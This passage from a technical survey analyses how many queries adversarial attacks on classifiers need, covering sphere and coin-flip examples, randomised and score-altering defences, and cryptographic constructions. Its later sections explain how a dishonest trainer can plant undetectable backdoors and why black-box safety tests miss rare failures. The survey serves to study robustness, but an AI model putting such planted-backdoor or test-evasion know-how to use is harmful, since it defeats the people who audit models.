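The second application uses a task from *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018). Half the inputs lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere an input is on. Głuch and Urbanke put the true border halfway between the spheres, at radius 1.15.

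The classifier is a "quadratic network", with one hidden layer whose units square their inputs. Its decision boundary is always an ellipsoid around the centre,

α₁z₁² + … + α_dz_d² = 1,

where the zᵢ are the input's coordinates after a rotation that the network has learned. The network assigns an input to the inner sphere if the sum is below 1. It is right on every input exactly when each αᵢ lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1.

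Gilmer and colleagues trained such a network in 500 dimensions on a million examples. It made no mistakes on 20 million test inputs, even though 325 of its 500 coefficients were outside the allowed range. A random point on the inner sphere has about 1/500 of its squared length along each axis, so the sum is close to the average of the αᵢ, and coefficients that are too large cancel those that are too small. An inner-sphere point close to an axis with αᵢ = 1.2 has a sum near 1.2, so the network misclassifies it, but random points almost never lie that close to one axis. Gilmer and colleagues estimated an error rate of about 10^−20 from the coefficients. When they trained the same network on 50 million examples, it learned a perfect boundary.

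Głuch and Urbanke report that the quadratic network trained on a million examples has an adversarial error of 1/2 at a distance of about 0.18. Gilmer and colleagues only plot the distances for that network. The 0.18 in their text is the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error for a different network, which has two layers of ordinary units and was trained on 50 million examples. For comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

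They also prove that errors must be close to most inputs unless the error rate is extremely low. Of all error regions with a given area on the sphere, a single round cap is the furthest from inputs on average. In 500 dimensions, if a classifier is wrong on 1 percent of the inner sphere, the average distance from an input to the nearest error is therefore at most about 0.10.

### Why high accuracy does not protect this network

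The accuracy bound gave a figure of 64 queries for this quadratic network. That figure holds only if errors are almost as rare at every point within the budget as they are on the data. A budget of 0.18 breaks this condition because the true border is only 0.15 from either sphere.

In their appendix, Głuch and Urbanke use a smaller budget of 0.1 and assume that points this far from the data are at most a constant factor more likely to be errors. This assumption is very unlikely to hold for an ellipsoid. Moving from radius 1 to 1.1 multiplies the sum by 1.21. If the average αᵢ is 0.8, in the middle of the allowed range, the typical sum rises from 0.8 to about 0.97, just short of the boundary. Under Gilmer and colleagues' approximation, a network that errs on 10^−20 of the inner sphere would err on roughly 5 percent of points at radius 1.1. The accuracy bound would then give a lower limit of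 fewer than three queries.

### What is proved for a single cap

Głuch and Urbanke also study a simpler error region to show that the network could be hard to attack even with an error rate of 1 percent. They replace the network's errors with a single cap that covers 1 percent of one of the spheres and points in a random direction. On the inner sphere, such a cap begins about 2.33/√d above the equator, or 0.104 in 500 dimensions. The budget equals this distance, so a white-box attacker can move any input on the cap's side of the equator into the cap.

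The attacker needs at least order d queries to come close to this. If two caps lie in perpendicular directions, some inputs can reach either cap but not their overlap, so a fixed rule must choose which cap to send them to. A rule that is almost perfect for one cap therefore cannot be almost perfect for the other. In high dimensions, nearly all directions are almost perpendicular to any given one, so each rule works for only an exponentially small share of caps. The entropy bound then gives the order d lower bound.

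The constants are again weak. In the published proof, "almost perpendicular" means within 1.8 degrees of a right angle. In 500 dimensions, about half of all directions fail this test, so the proof gives no bound. In 3,072 dimensions, it shows that an attacker needs at least about two queries, and in 150,528 dimensions, about 110. The bound also applies only to attackers that reach about 99.96 percent of the white-box error. A more careful calculation with the same geometry lowers this threshold to around 90 percent.

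The bound for the usual target, half the white-box error, comes from a different count. Suppose a fixed rule has to work for N caps in perpendicular directions. For any one cap, an input starts more than halfway from the equator to the cap with probability about 12 percent. Otherwise, the move has to cover at least half that distance, and a move within the budget can do this for at most four perpendicular caps at once, because 4 × (1/2)² = 1. On average, a moved input therefore lies in at most 0.12N + 4 of the caps. Reaching half the white-box error for every cap means moving a quarter of the sphere into each, for an average of N/4, so N can be at most about 31. A set of directions with no more than about 31 nearly perpendicular members is still an exponentially small share of all directions, so the bound remains of order d.

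Order d queries are also enough to reach half the white-box error. The attacker queries random points on both spheres and averages the ones the classifier gets wrong. This average points roughly towards the cap, and she moves every input in that direction. If the direction is within about 45 degrees of the right one, a quarter of the sphere ends up in the cap. Getting that close takes about 0.14d misclassified points, and only one in a hundred queries on the sphere with the cap gives one. In 500 dimensions, she needs about 14,000 queries across the two spheres. She can choose them all in advance. An attacker who searched near the first error she found would probably need fewer.

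Głuch and Urbanke infer that limiting the attacker to order d queries makes the classifier secure against perturbations √d times larger. They compare with their earlier estimate that a white-box attacker needs a perturbation of only order 1/d. But for a single cap, which is the best possible error region in the theorem of Gilmer and colleagues, the white-box attacker needs a perturbation of order 1/√d, so the advantage of √d disappears.

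### What is conjectured for the network

To get from one cap to the quadratic network, Głuch and Urbanke consider error regions made of k smaller caps. If the caps point in independent random directions, an attack that defeats k of them can also be used against one. The attacker adds k − 1 imaginary caps to the real one and answers any query that falls in them herself, so the imaginary caps require no extra queries. If the directions are at fixed angles to each other, she has to rotate each query k ways, and the bound is divided by k.

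| Error region | Lower bound | Status |
|---|---|---|
| One random cap | order d | proved, with an upper bound of order d |
| k caps, independent directions | order d | depends on the cap conjecture |
| k caps, fixed relative angles | order d/k | depends on the cap conjecture |
| Quadratic network | order d | conjectured, with about d² queries probably enough |

The "cap conjecture" is that an attacker still needs order d queries even when she only has to reach a share 1/(2k) of the white-box error and is allowed to fail most of the time. Even if it is true, the argument needs a further conjecture, that the network is at least as hard to attack as the caps. The errors of an ellipsoid lie along perpendicular axes, so they most resemble caps at fixed angles. With k = d such caps, the bound d/k is only a constant.

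The estimate of d² comes from counting the parameters that describe the boundary. An ellipsoid around a known centre has d(d + 1)/2 parameters, or 125,250 in 500 dimensions. An attacker who sees only labels would need several queries to find each one accurately. If the network returns its raw score, each query gives a linear equation in these parameters and a constant term, so 125,251 well-chosen queries determine the network exactly. An attacker who only has to find one badly wrong axis may need far fewer queries, since d numbers describe its direction.

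### Adding randomness on purpose

The uncertainty in these examples comes from the training data. Głuch and Urbanke (2019), in *Constructing a provably adversarially-robust classifier from a high accuracy one*, instead add uncertainty to any accurate classifier f, as long as the two classes are at least s apart.

The defence first divides the input space at random into cells no wider than s. It then gives every point in a cell the label that f returns most often on data from that cell. Since a cell is too narrow to contain data from both classes, the new classifier gets a cell wrong only if f is wrong on at least half of the data in it. The error rate therefore at most doubles. This is a form of smoothing, because the majority label in each cell replaces isolated errors of f.

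The new classifier can change its answer only at the border of a cell. For a suitable random partition, two points a distance ρ apart fall in different cells with probability of order √d ρ/s. An attacker who doesn't know the partition therefore has at most about this chance of success when she moves an input by ρ. If the defence keeps the same partition for q queries, the chance that any of them crosses a border is at most q times as large. Głuch and Urbanke restate this in the later paper as a lower bound on the query complexity of order

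s/(√d ρ).

Ignoring constants, a guarantee of 100 queries for a 32 by 32 colour image requires ρ to be at most s/(100 × √3,072), or about s/5,500. When colour values run from 0 to 1, the largest possible ℓ2 distance between two such images is √3,072, or about 55.4, which separates an image of all 0s from an image of all 1s. Even with classes that far apart, ρ could be at most 0.01, equivalent to changing one colour value of one pixel by 0.01. For images of any size, s is at most √d, so a guarantee of q queries requires ρ to be at most 1/q.

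The restated theorem cannot hold for every budget. If ρ is close to zero and the new classifier makes some ordinary errors, an attacker who leaves every input unchanged achieves at least half the white-box error. The query complexity is then zero, but the formula gives a huge number. The 2019 proof limits the chance of fooling the classifier on a fresh input.

That proof also assumes that each query is a small perturbation of a fresh input. An attacker could instead search along the line between two images of different classes. If the partition stays the same, binary search finds a border to within 0.01 after at most 13 queries, and the proof does not cover what she learns from this search. Drawing a new partition for every query prevents this. The chance of success per attempt then stays at order √d ρ/s however many queries she makes, but inputs near a border may get a different label each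 time.

The method is also hard to run on images. Głuch and Urbanke need unlabelled data from the same source to find the majority label in each cell, and the amount grows at least in proportion to the number of cells that the data occupy. Even a simple partition into cubes has 10^3,072 cells for the small colour image if s is 5.54, though the data could occupy far fewer if they lie on a surface of low dimension. Without unlabelled data, the defence can query f at random points in the cell, but the guarantee no longer holds, because an accurate classifier can assign any label where there are no data.

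### Later defences and adaptive attacks

More recent defences use kinds of randomness that need less computation, such as adding noise to the input or to the classifier's scores. *Random Logit Scaling*, a defence from 2026, multiplies all the scores by the same random number, which leaves the predicted class unchanged. Javeri and colleagues compared these with two defences that use no randomness. One is AAA ("Adversarial Attack on Attackers"), which changes the scores so that their slope often points the wrong way. The other is their own Gradient Confusion Defense, which uses the network's internal gradients to turn the visible slope away from the true one.

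They attacked a CIFAR-10 network with up to 1,000 queries per image and an ℓ∞ budget of 0.05. The Square attack changes random square patches and keeps the changes that lower the margin.

| Defence | Random? | Square attack succeeds | SignHunter succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 99.4% | 99.0% |
| Noise on the input | yes | 80.5% | 66.5% |
| Noise on the scores | yes | 64.1% | 38.8% |
| Random scaling of the scores | yes | 47.3% | 21.1% |
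| AAA | no | 43.4% | 32.1% |
| Gradient confusion | no | 30.7% | 14.5% |

Successful Square attacks needed an average of 11 queries against gradient confusion and 112 against the undefended network. The defence stops many of the longer searches, but attacks on easy images still succeed after few queries.

Javeri and colleagues also prove two theorems about their defence. The first shows that an attacker who tries random steps has a probability of at least roughly θ/180 of misjudging whether a small step helps, where θ is the angle in degrees between the visible slope and the true one. They measured average angles of about 25 to 28 degrees during attacks on CIFAR-10, which corresponds to misjudging around 15 percent of steps. An attacker who judges the rest correctly can still make progress. The second theorem gives a weaker convergence guarantee for attacks that estimate gradients, but this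 does not prove that those attacks are slower, and it does not rule out other attacks.

Attackers usually counter random noise by submitting the same input several times and averaging the scores. Averaging k independent answers reduces the noise by a factor of √k, so an attacker needs about 100 times as many queries to offset noise ten times as strong. This can add many queries, but not exponentially many. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) tested averaging on CIFAR-10 with between 1 and 100 queries per step. In the main results, which go up to 10 queries per step, the attack succeeded on almost 80 percent of images against noise on the input and almost 70 percent against noise on the scores, but it succeeded less often against random scaling. Averaging does not defeat the random partitions of Głuch and Urbanke, because their limit on the chance of an error holds at every point within the query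 budget, though that budget has to be tiny.

Averaging has no effect on a deterministic defence, but an attacker can exploit its fixed pattern. In *Dashed Line Defense*, Fu, Guo and Luo (2026) attacked AAA by first lowering the visible loss, then reversing direction each time progress stopped. This change reduced the network's accuracy under attack from 61.7 to 41.5 percent. They propose a replacement in which the visible loss jumps between rising and falling branches, so that the attacker cannot tell which direction to follow.

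Javeri and colleagues tried averaging and a second adaptive attack, Pendulum, on an ImageNet network. The better of the two succeeded on 40.5 percent of images against AAA and 36.2 percent against random scaling. Against gradient confusion, the better one succeeded on 30.1 percent, less than the ordinary Square attack's 33.8 percent, though an attack designed specifically for that defence might do better.

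A defence that changes the scores but keeps the predicted class neither helps nor hinders an attacker who uses only the labels, as Fu and colleagues acknowledge about their own method. Such a defence therefore cannot force an attacker to make more queries than the best label-only attack needs.

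## Inputs with independent coordinates

The exponential lower bounds for smooth classifiers and convex detectors depend on errors that take up a tiny fraction of the space the attacker has to search. An error region of ordinary size is easier to find. Suppose it has probability p, say 1 percent, and the coordinates of an input are independent, so that knowing some of them does not help predict the others. An attacker with label access can then find an error near almost any input, using a number of queries that grows only polynomially with d and 1/p. But in general she has to query inputs far from the one she is attacking. If she queries only inputs within her perturbation budget, the number of queries she needs can grow faster than any polynomial.

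The budget here is a number of coordinates. Changing one coordinate costs 1, however large the change is.

### Errors near almost every input

Suppose an input is 10,000 coin flips and the classifier is wrong whenever at least 5,116 of them are heads, which happens about 1 percent of the time. An input with 5,000 heads, the average, becomes an error after 116 tails are changed to heads. About 99 percent of inputs have at least 4,884 heads and are therefore within 232 changes of an error.

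Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure, and it holds for an error region of any shape. Let D(x) be the number of changes that input x needs to reach the region. Changing one coordinate changes D by at most 1. McDiarmid's inequality states that a function of this kind, with independent coordinates, falls b or more below its average with probability at most e^(−2b²/d). Now take b to be the average of D. The function falls that far whenever D is zero, which happens with probability p, so p is at most e^(−2b²/d) and the average distance is at most

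√(d ln(1/p) / 2).

For d = 10,000 and p = 0.01 this is 152 changes, compared with the true average of about 116 in the coin example.

Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, applied results of this type to classifiers. One of them, due to Michel Talagrand, limits the share of inputs that are more than b changes from the error region to e^(−b²/d)/p. All but a share δ of inputs are therefore within

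√(d ln(1/(pδ)))

changes of an error. With p and δ both 1 percent, that is 304 changes out of 10,000 coordinates.

The theorem proves that the errors exist, but it doesn't show an attacker how to find them. There are more than 10^580 ways to choose 304 coordinates out of 10,000.

### Fixing one coordinate at a time

In *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018) showed that the time needed to find nearby errors cannot protect a classifier if the input coordinates are independent and the error rate is fairly high. Their attack adapts a method from cryptography for studying how many participants a cheat must corrupt to control a jointly tossed coin.

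The attacker fixes the coordinates one at a time, in order. At each step she estimates the probability that the finished input will be an error if she draws the remaining coordinates at random. She does this by querying many random completions and counting the errors. The probability starts at p and is 0 or 1 once she has fixed the last coordinate.

She changes a coordinate if some value would raise the chance by at least a fixed amount t, or if the input's own value would lower it by at least t. In either case, she picks the value that gives the highest chance. She leaves all other coordinates unchanged.

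The coordinates she leaves alone push the chance up and down at random by less than t each, so together they usually move it by no more than about t√d. To keep them from pushing it to zero, she needs t√d to be well below p. Each change is worth about t or more, so she makes roughly 1/t changes, which is at least √d/p. More precisely, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody guarantee a success rate of r with an average of at most

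(2/p) √(d ln(2/(1 − r)))

changes. For d = 10,000 and a success rate of 99 percent, this is 921 changes if the classifier is wrong half the time and 4,604 if it is wrong 10 percent of the time. At an error rate of 1 percent it is 46,036, more than the number of coordinates. The guarantee is useful only for error rates above about 4.6 percent.

### Multiplying the chance instead

Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019), in *Computational Concentration of Measure*, removed this restriction by measuring progress as a ratio. A fixed step of 0.01 is small when the chance is one half, but when the chance is 0.01 a single step of that size can reduce it to zero. Their attacker chooses a small number λ and treats each coordinate as follows:

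1. If the input's own value would bring the chance below a tiny cut-off, she gives up.
2. If the best available value multiplies the chance by at least e^λ, she uses it.
3. If the input's own value would divide the chance by e^λ or more, she uses the best value instead.
4. Otherwise she leaves the coordinate alone.

In the coin example, the best λ is about 0.03, so a change has to raise the chance by at least 3.1 percent of its current value. Heads on the first flip raises it by only 2.7 percent, so she leaves that flip as it is. Later flips matter more because fewer remain to make up the shortfall. If half the flips so far are heads, the effect of another head reaches the threshold after about 1,500 flips, and she starts turning tails into heads.

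If she knew every chance exactly and never had to give up, she would always succeed. She never accepts a value that would reduce the chance to zero, so the chance must be 1 at the end.

The logarithm of the chance shows how many changes she makes. It starts at ln p and ends at ln 1 = 0, so it rises by ln(1/p) in total. A random value for a coordinate leaves the chance the same on average, but the average logarithm falls slightly. For example, if the chance is equally likely to rise or fall by 3 percent, its logarithm falls by 0.00045 on average. Etesami and colleagues prove that this loss is at most λ²/2 per coordinate. Every change gains at least λ, either by raising the logarithm or by avoiding a drop. If K is the average number of changes, then

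λK − dλ²/2 ≤ ln(1/p), so K ≤ ln(1/p)/λ + dλ/2.

A small λ makes her change coordinates for little gain, while a large one lets the losses build up. The best choice is λ = √(2 ln(1/p)/d), which makes the two terms equal and gives

K ≤ √(2d ln(1/p)).

For d = 10,000 and p = 0.01, this is about 303 changes. It is always exactly twice the bound on the average distance to an error, so having to search at most doubles the number of changes the attacker needs, relative to that bound.

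| Error rate p | Average distance, at most | Average changes, ratio rule | Average changes, fixed-step rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 59 | 118 | 921 |
| 10% | 107 | 215 | 4,604 |
| 1% | 152 | 303 | no guarantee |
| 0.1% | 186 | 372 | no guarantee |
| 1 in a million | 263 | 526 | no guarantee |

The table is for 10,000 coordinates, and the last column is for a success rate of 99 percent. Reducing the classifier's error rate from 1 percent to one in a million raises the ratio rule's average from 303 changes to only 526.

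The number of changes rarely goes far above the average. The probability that the attacker makes k or more changes is at most e^(dλ² − kλ)/p. Setting λ = k/(2d) gives a bound of e^(−k²/(4d))/p, so for the same d and p the attacker makes fewer than 607 changes 99 percent of the time. That is again twice the distance within which Talagrand's bound guarantees an error.

### What the estimates cost

A real attacker has to estimate the chances from queries, and a small chance takes many queries to estimate, so she needs a cut-off. Etesami and colleagues show that she seldom reaches it, because the logarithm of the chance behaves almost like a random walk with steps of at most λ. With estimates in place of exact values, the attack succeeds with probability at least 1 − δ and uses a number of queries polynomial in d, 1/p and 1/δ.

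A polynomial number of queries can still be impractical. For d = 10,000 and p = δ = 0.01, the cut-off in the proof is a chance of about 8 × 10^−12, and the proof's settings require more than 10^33 samples per coordinate. A less careful attacker could manage with far fewer. To tell whether a coordinate changes a chance of 1 percent by 3 percent of its value, she might estimate the chance to within 1 percent of its value, which takes about a million completions. With two possible values for each of 10,000 coordinates, she would need 20 billion queries for one input. She also needs the true class of every completion to know whether the classifier's answer is an error. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody let her look it up, but if the inputs are photographs, somebody would have to label the completions.

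Accuracy therefore protects a classifier here mainly by making errors rarer and harder to find. At an error rate of one in a million, random testing takes a million queries on average to find even one error.

The result does not contradict the earlier exponential bounds, because 1/p is exponential or infinite in those examples. The hidden dip has its error at a single point, which has probability zero if the inputs are spread over a continuous range. Lowd and Meek's spammer is looking for one combination out of 2^n, where n is the number of features. If the coordinates are independent and the error rate is small but not exponentially small, no arrangement of the errors can force the attacker to make exponentially many queries.

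### Queries that stay close to the input

The attack's first queries share only one coordinate with the input under attack, and their other coordinates are random. Etesami and colleagues prove that an attacker cannot in general avoid distant queries, even though she wants an error only a few hundred changes away.

The first result is about a non-adaptive attacker, who fixes her list of queries in advance. Each query must be within d^(1−c) changes of x, for some constant c > 0, and she succeeds if at least one query is an error. The theorem is that no list of polynomial length works for every error region.

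The proof uses a random half-space, meaning everything on one side of a flat border whose direction is random. Each coordinate of an input is +1 or −1 with equal probability. The designer picks a random sign aᵢ for each coordinate, and the classifier is wrong whenever

a₁x₁ + … + a_dx_d ≤ 0.

This sum is typically about √d in size. Suppose d = 10,000 and the sum at x is 100. Changing a coordinate lowers the sum by 2 if aᵢxᵢ is +1 and raises it by 2 otherwise. An attacker who knew the signs would need only 50 changes. One who doesn't know them picks a helpful coordinate about half the time. If her budget is 118 changes, the average that the ratio rule guarantees at p = 1/2, at least 84 of them have to be helpful, which has a probability below 1 in 24,000. With fewer changes, the probability of success is even lower.

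Each input on her list has at most this probability of being an error, so her list needs more than 12,000 inputs to have an even chance of containing one. With a million coordinates, a sum of 1,000 and a budget of 1,177 changes, she needs more than 10^45 inputs. The bound grows roughly like e^(√d/9.4), slower than the exponential bound for the hidden dip but faster than any polynomial. It is an average-case bound, because the half-space is random.

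The theorem also holds for classifiers that are wrong on less than half of all inputs, which are more realistic targets. It covers any constants p and δ whose sum is less than 1. If the sum is more than 1, the attacker can submit x unchanged, since x is already an error with probability p.

Choosing queries adaptively does not help if they all stay within the budget. As with the hidden dip, every answer before the first success is the same, so an adaptive attacker could just as well choose all her queries in advance. The theorem for non-adaptive attackers therefore applies to her too.

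For this half-space, being able to query distant inputs matters more than being able to adapt the queries. The theorem requires a successful input to be on the list, so it does not cover an attacker who queries distant inputs and then computes her attack from the answers. Suppose she queries 10,000 random inputs, all chosen in advance. For each coordinate, she compares how often the classifier is wrong when that coordinate is +1 and when it is −1. The two rates differ by about 0.8 percentage points, in a direction that depends on aᵢ, which is enough to guess about 79 percent of the signs correctly. If she then changes 300 coordinates that seem helpful, the sum falls by about 345, which turns more than 99 percent of inputs into errors. The algorithm of Etesami and colleagues adapts its queries because it has to work for error regions of every shape, where the effect of one coordinate may depend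 on the values of those before it.

The argument about confined queries also assumes that the attacker sees only labels. If the classifier returned the sum as a score, an attacker could change one coordinate at a time and keep each change that lowered the sum. Starting from a sum of 100, she would need 50 helpful changes and would find them in about 100 queries, all close to x. With a million coordinates and a sum of 1,000, she would need about 1,000 queries instead of more than 10^45. SignHunter can keep its queries within the budget because it uses scores.

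### Other distances and real images

The results are weaker for straight-line (ℓ2) distance. Suppose the coordinates are independent and each follows the standard normal distribution. By the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality, of all regions with a given probability, a half-space has the fewest inputs within any given ℓ2 distance. An error region with probability 1 percent is therefore within 4.65 of at least 99 percent of inputs, in any number of dimensions. For comparison, a typical input with 10,000 coordinates has length 100.

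Etesami and colleagues reach an ℓ2 distance of order d^(1/4) times a power of log d. Their attacker changes about √d coordinates by roughly 1 each, which gives an ℓ2 distance of about √(√d) = d^(1/4). For 10,000 coordinates this is 10 before the logarithmic factor, and it keeps growing with d, although the distance to the nearest errors does not. They note that the result is not tight. It leaves open whether polynomially many queries are enough for an attacker with an ℓ2 budget of 5. For ℓ1 distance, they find an efficient attack with a budget of order √(d ln(1/(pδ))).

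Images pose a more basic problem because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Etesami and colleagues say that their attacks do not rule out robust classifiers for images. Their algorithm can handle coordinates that depend on earlier ones, but each change then affects how the attacker draws all the later coordinates. If she changes the first pixel, the rest of the picture may change too, and the result need not resemble the original photograph. This is acceptable for rigging a joint coin toss, where later participants react to earlier messages, but it is not a small perturbation of a given image.

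The reason given here also probably does not explain why errors on images are close to most inputs. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (Pal, Sulam and Vidal, 2023) proves that a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has nearly all its probability in a set whose volume shrinks exponentially with the dimension. If the classes are also far enough apart, a robust classifier exists. Uniformly random inputs are spread too widely to meet the first condition, but photographs may meet it. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues, 2026) compares the same images at different resolutions and finds that each class occupies an exponentially shrinking part of the space as the resolution rises. Adversarial examples nevertheless became easier to construct at higher resolutions, and the paper leaves open whether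 the data or the networks are responsible.

Two sets of measurements on CIFAR-10 suggest that the vulnerability comes from the networks. In *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019) searched for an error region that was close to as few images as possible. They found one that contained 14.22 percent of test images and was within an ℓ∞ distance of 8/255 from only 29.21 percent. A network trained to resist attacks misclassified a similar share of unaltered images, 12.70 percent, but attacks limited to the same distance succeeded on 52.96 percent.

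*Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (Prescott, Zhang and Evans, 2021) found even more isolated error regions. It estimates that an imperfect classifier could have no errors within this budget for more than 93 percent of images, up from about 82 percent with the earlier method. Neither group built such a classifier, and one may be hard to learn. But if concentration were the only limit on robustness, the networks could be far more robust than they are.

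## Errors that only a secret unlocks

The attack on independent coordinates takes exponentially many queries if errors are exponentially rare, even when every input is only a few changes away from an error. A designer can create such errors by giving the classifier a secret. How the classifier uses the secret determines whether the attacker is limited by the number of queries or by computing time.

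### A secret of k bits

Suppose that inputs are strings of bits. The designer of a classifier picks at random one of the 2^k possible patterns for k fixed positions. The attacker knows the positions but not the pattern. The classifier is wrong on every input with this pattern and right on all others, so changing at most k bits turns any input into an error.

The attacker starts from an input that the classifier gets right, which rules out that input's pattern. The other 2^k − 1 patterns are equally likely. As with Lowd and Meek's spam filter, each failed query rules out only one more, so she needs 2^(k−1) queries on average to reach an input that the classifier gets wrong. That is 524,288 for k = 20. For k = 64 it is about 9 × 10^18, which would take nearly 300,000 years at a million queries a second.

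An attacker who can read the weights needs no queries. A network can check for the secret pattern 101 with a single unit that computes x₁ − x₂ + x₃ and fires when the result is 2, which happens only for 101. The attacker can read the pattern from the signs of the three weights, since a positive weight means 1 and a negative weight means 0.

The attacker could also learn the secret from the scores if they depended on the unit's sum and not just on whether the unit fires. She could flip the k bits one at a time and see which flips raise the sum. With k = 20, she would know the secret after 21 queries.

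### Rare failures in safety tests

A tester looking for a rare failure has much the same problem, except that testers often draw their tests at random. *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* calculates how many tests this takes. If each independent test triggers the failure with probability t, the chance that m tests all miss it is (1 − t)^m, which is at most e^(−tm). To miss the failure with probability at most f, it is enough to run

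m = ln(1/f)/t

tests. For t = 0.001 and f = 0.05 this is 2,996 tests, one more than the exact minimum. For t = 10^−6 it is about 3 million. A failure this rare would still occur about 1,000 times a day in a system that handles a billion requests a day.

For the 20-bit secret, t is just under one in a million, and random testing takes about 3.1 million tests to find an error with 95 percent probability. Working through the patterns without repeats takes about a million tests for the same probability, because each failed test makes the remaining patterns more likely to be the secret.

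Adapting queries to earlier answers doesn't help in the paper's worst-case example, because a random function decides which inputs trigger the failure. Each new query triggers it with probability t, whatever the earlier answers were, so the chance that m new queries all miss it is exactly (1 − t)^m. If t is one in a million, even an adaptive tester needs about 3 million queries for a 95 percent chance of finding the failure. The paper's bound of mt on the chance of success is looser and shows only that at least 950,000 are needed.

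Here t is the failure rate in the tests, and the rate in use can be much higher. One of the paper's examples is a self-driving car whose developers rarely test it in snow but whose owner lives in a snowy region.

### Signatures that block an attack

Digital signatures can provide a computational barrier that remains even if the weights leak. A signer uses a private key to compute a short string, the signature, from a message. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the signature fits the message. Without the private key, no polynomial-time algorithm can produce a valid signature for a new message, even when given signatures for other messages. Such schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse. Much of modern cryptography assumes that one-way functions exist.

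*Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness* adds a signature check to a classifier h that is accurate but easy to fool. Each input in the new task consists of an original input x, a signature of x and a public key. Whoever creates the input generates a fresh pair of keys and signs x. The new classifier returns h(x) if the signature is valid and otherwise rejects the input without naming a class.

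The attacker can change a limited number of coordinates anywhere in the input. Changing only the signature does not help her, because x stays the same. If she changes x, she needs a new signature that fits the public key, and she cannot compute one. If she signs the changed x with her own keys, she must also replace the public key. The input stores this key in an error-correcting code, which spreads it over so many coordinates that replacing it would exceed her limit. An efficient attacker therefore fools the new classifier on hardly more inputs than it gets wrong without an attack.

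This attacker knows the input and its true class, can query the classifier and can draw fresh examples. She lacks only the private key for the input she is attacking. The wrapper stores no secret in the classifier, so publishing the weights would not help her forge a signature.

An attacker with unlimited computing power can try every possible signature until one is valid. For a 128-bit signature this takes up to 2^128 checks, or about 11 trillion years at 10^18 checks a second. The search needs no queries, because she can check each signature with the public key. If h has an adversarial example at a distance of b changes from x, the new classifier has one at a distance of at most b plus the length of the signature.

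The attacker may need queries to find an adversarial example for h, but the wrapper doesn't increase the number she needs. She can sign any input with her own keys, submit it and read off h's answer. If only queries count, the wrapped classifier is as easy to attack as the original.

The protection comes from rejecting changed inputs, and a rejection counts as a failed attack under the definition. But harmless changes to x, such as compressing a photograph, also make the signature invalid. Some systems, such as one that reads traffic signs in a moving car, also cannot decline to answer.

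The classifier in a second construction always outputs a class, but its task is artificial. Inputs of class 1 contain n copies of a valid signature, and inputs of class 0 contain n copies of an invalid one. The classifier returns 1 if any copy is valid. An attacker can turn a 1 into a 0 only by spoiling all n copies, which takes more changes than she is allowed, and a 0 into a 1 only by forging a signature. An efficient attacker almost never succeeds, while one with unlimited computation can forge a signature for every input of class 0, which is half of all inputs.

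These forgeries count as errors only because the definition uses the true class of the original input. A forged input contains a valid signature, the feature that distinguishes class 1, so the classifier's answer could be correct under the other definition.

Neither construction contradicts the efficient attack on independent coordinates, because a signature depends on the message it signs.

### Planted errors

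Signatures can also hide errors that somebody has added on purpose. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) considers a company that pays an outside firm to train a classifier. A dishonest firm could plant errors that only the holder of a key can reach. Someone with the key can control the classifier's answer by making a small change to any input. The paper starts with a random secret, much like the k-bit one, that a reader of the weights could find. It then replaces the secret with a signature check, so the weights contain only the public key.

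If one-way functions exist, an efficient tester who can query both the original classifier and the altered one has only a negligible chance of finding an input on which they differ, meaning a chance that shrinks faster than one over any polynomial. Accuracy tests therefore give the same results for both classifiers, and a search for adversarial examples finds only those that the original already had. Reading the altered classifier's code may reveal a signature check, but neither the code nor other people's planted errors make it feasible to find a new one.

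If the weights stay hidden, even unlimited computing power does not help. As with the hidden dip, an attacker who knows the original classifier can predict every answer before the first success, so she could fix all her queries in advance. No fixed query can contain a valid signature for more than a negligible share of keys, since otherwise anyone could forge signatures by writing that query down. Her chance of success is at most q times this share. The cryptographic assumption is needed only when she has the weights:

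| Attacker | k-bit secret | Signature check |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only, unlimited computing | about 2^(k−1) queries | negligible chance with polynomially many queries |
| Weights, limited computing | no queries | infeasible |
| Weights, unlimited computing | no queries | no queries |

The table covers only planted errors. An ordinary network also has adversarial examples that nobody planted, and the theorem does not show that those are hard to find.

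Goldwasser and colleagues also prove a stronger result for certain simple networks built on random features. Under other cryptographic assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish an altered network from a clean one, even with all the weights and the training data. An efficient certifier that never approves a network with adversarial examples must reject the altered network. Since it cannot distinguish the two, it must almost always reject the clean network too, even if it is robust.

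A defender can reduce the risk from planted errors without detecting them by averaging the classifier's answers over random noise added to the input. This neutralises errors triggered by input changes within a chosen distance, but a dishonest trainer who knows that distance can plant errors that larger changes trigger.

*Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation* also has a cryptographic result, but it requires more to be kept secret. Each input has two parts, x and π, and the model fails when a certain function of π equals x. Someone with a secret key can find a suitable π for any x, while a random test triggers the failure with probability 2^−n, where n is the length of x in bits. But a tester who could compute the function would not need the key, since she could pick any π and calculate the matching x. The function must therefore be hidden from her, whereas the checking procedure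 of a signature scheme can be public.

### Attacks that need no queries

The owner of a model can use planted errors as a watermark by showing that she knows inputs on which a copy of her model fails. Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues (2024), in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, prove that every learnable classification task has at least one of three things: a watermark, a defence or a transferable attack. A transferable attack produces inputs that look ordinary to every defender with limited resources but still cause it to make errors. The inputs can be anything, with no perturbation budget, but the defender can flag suspicious ones.

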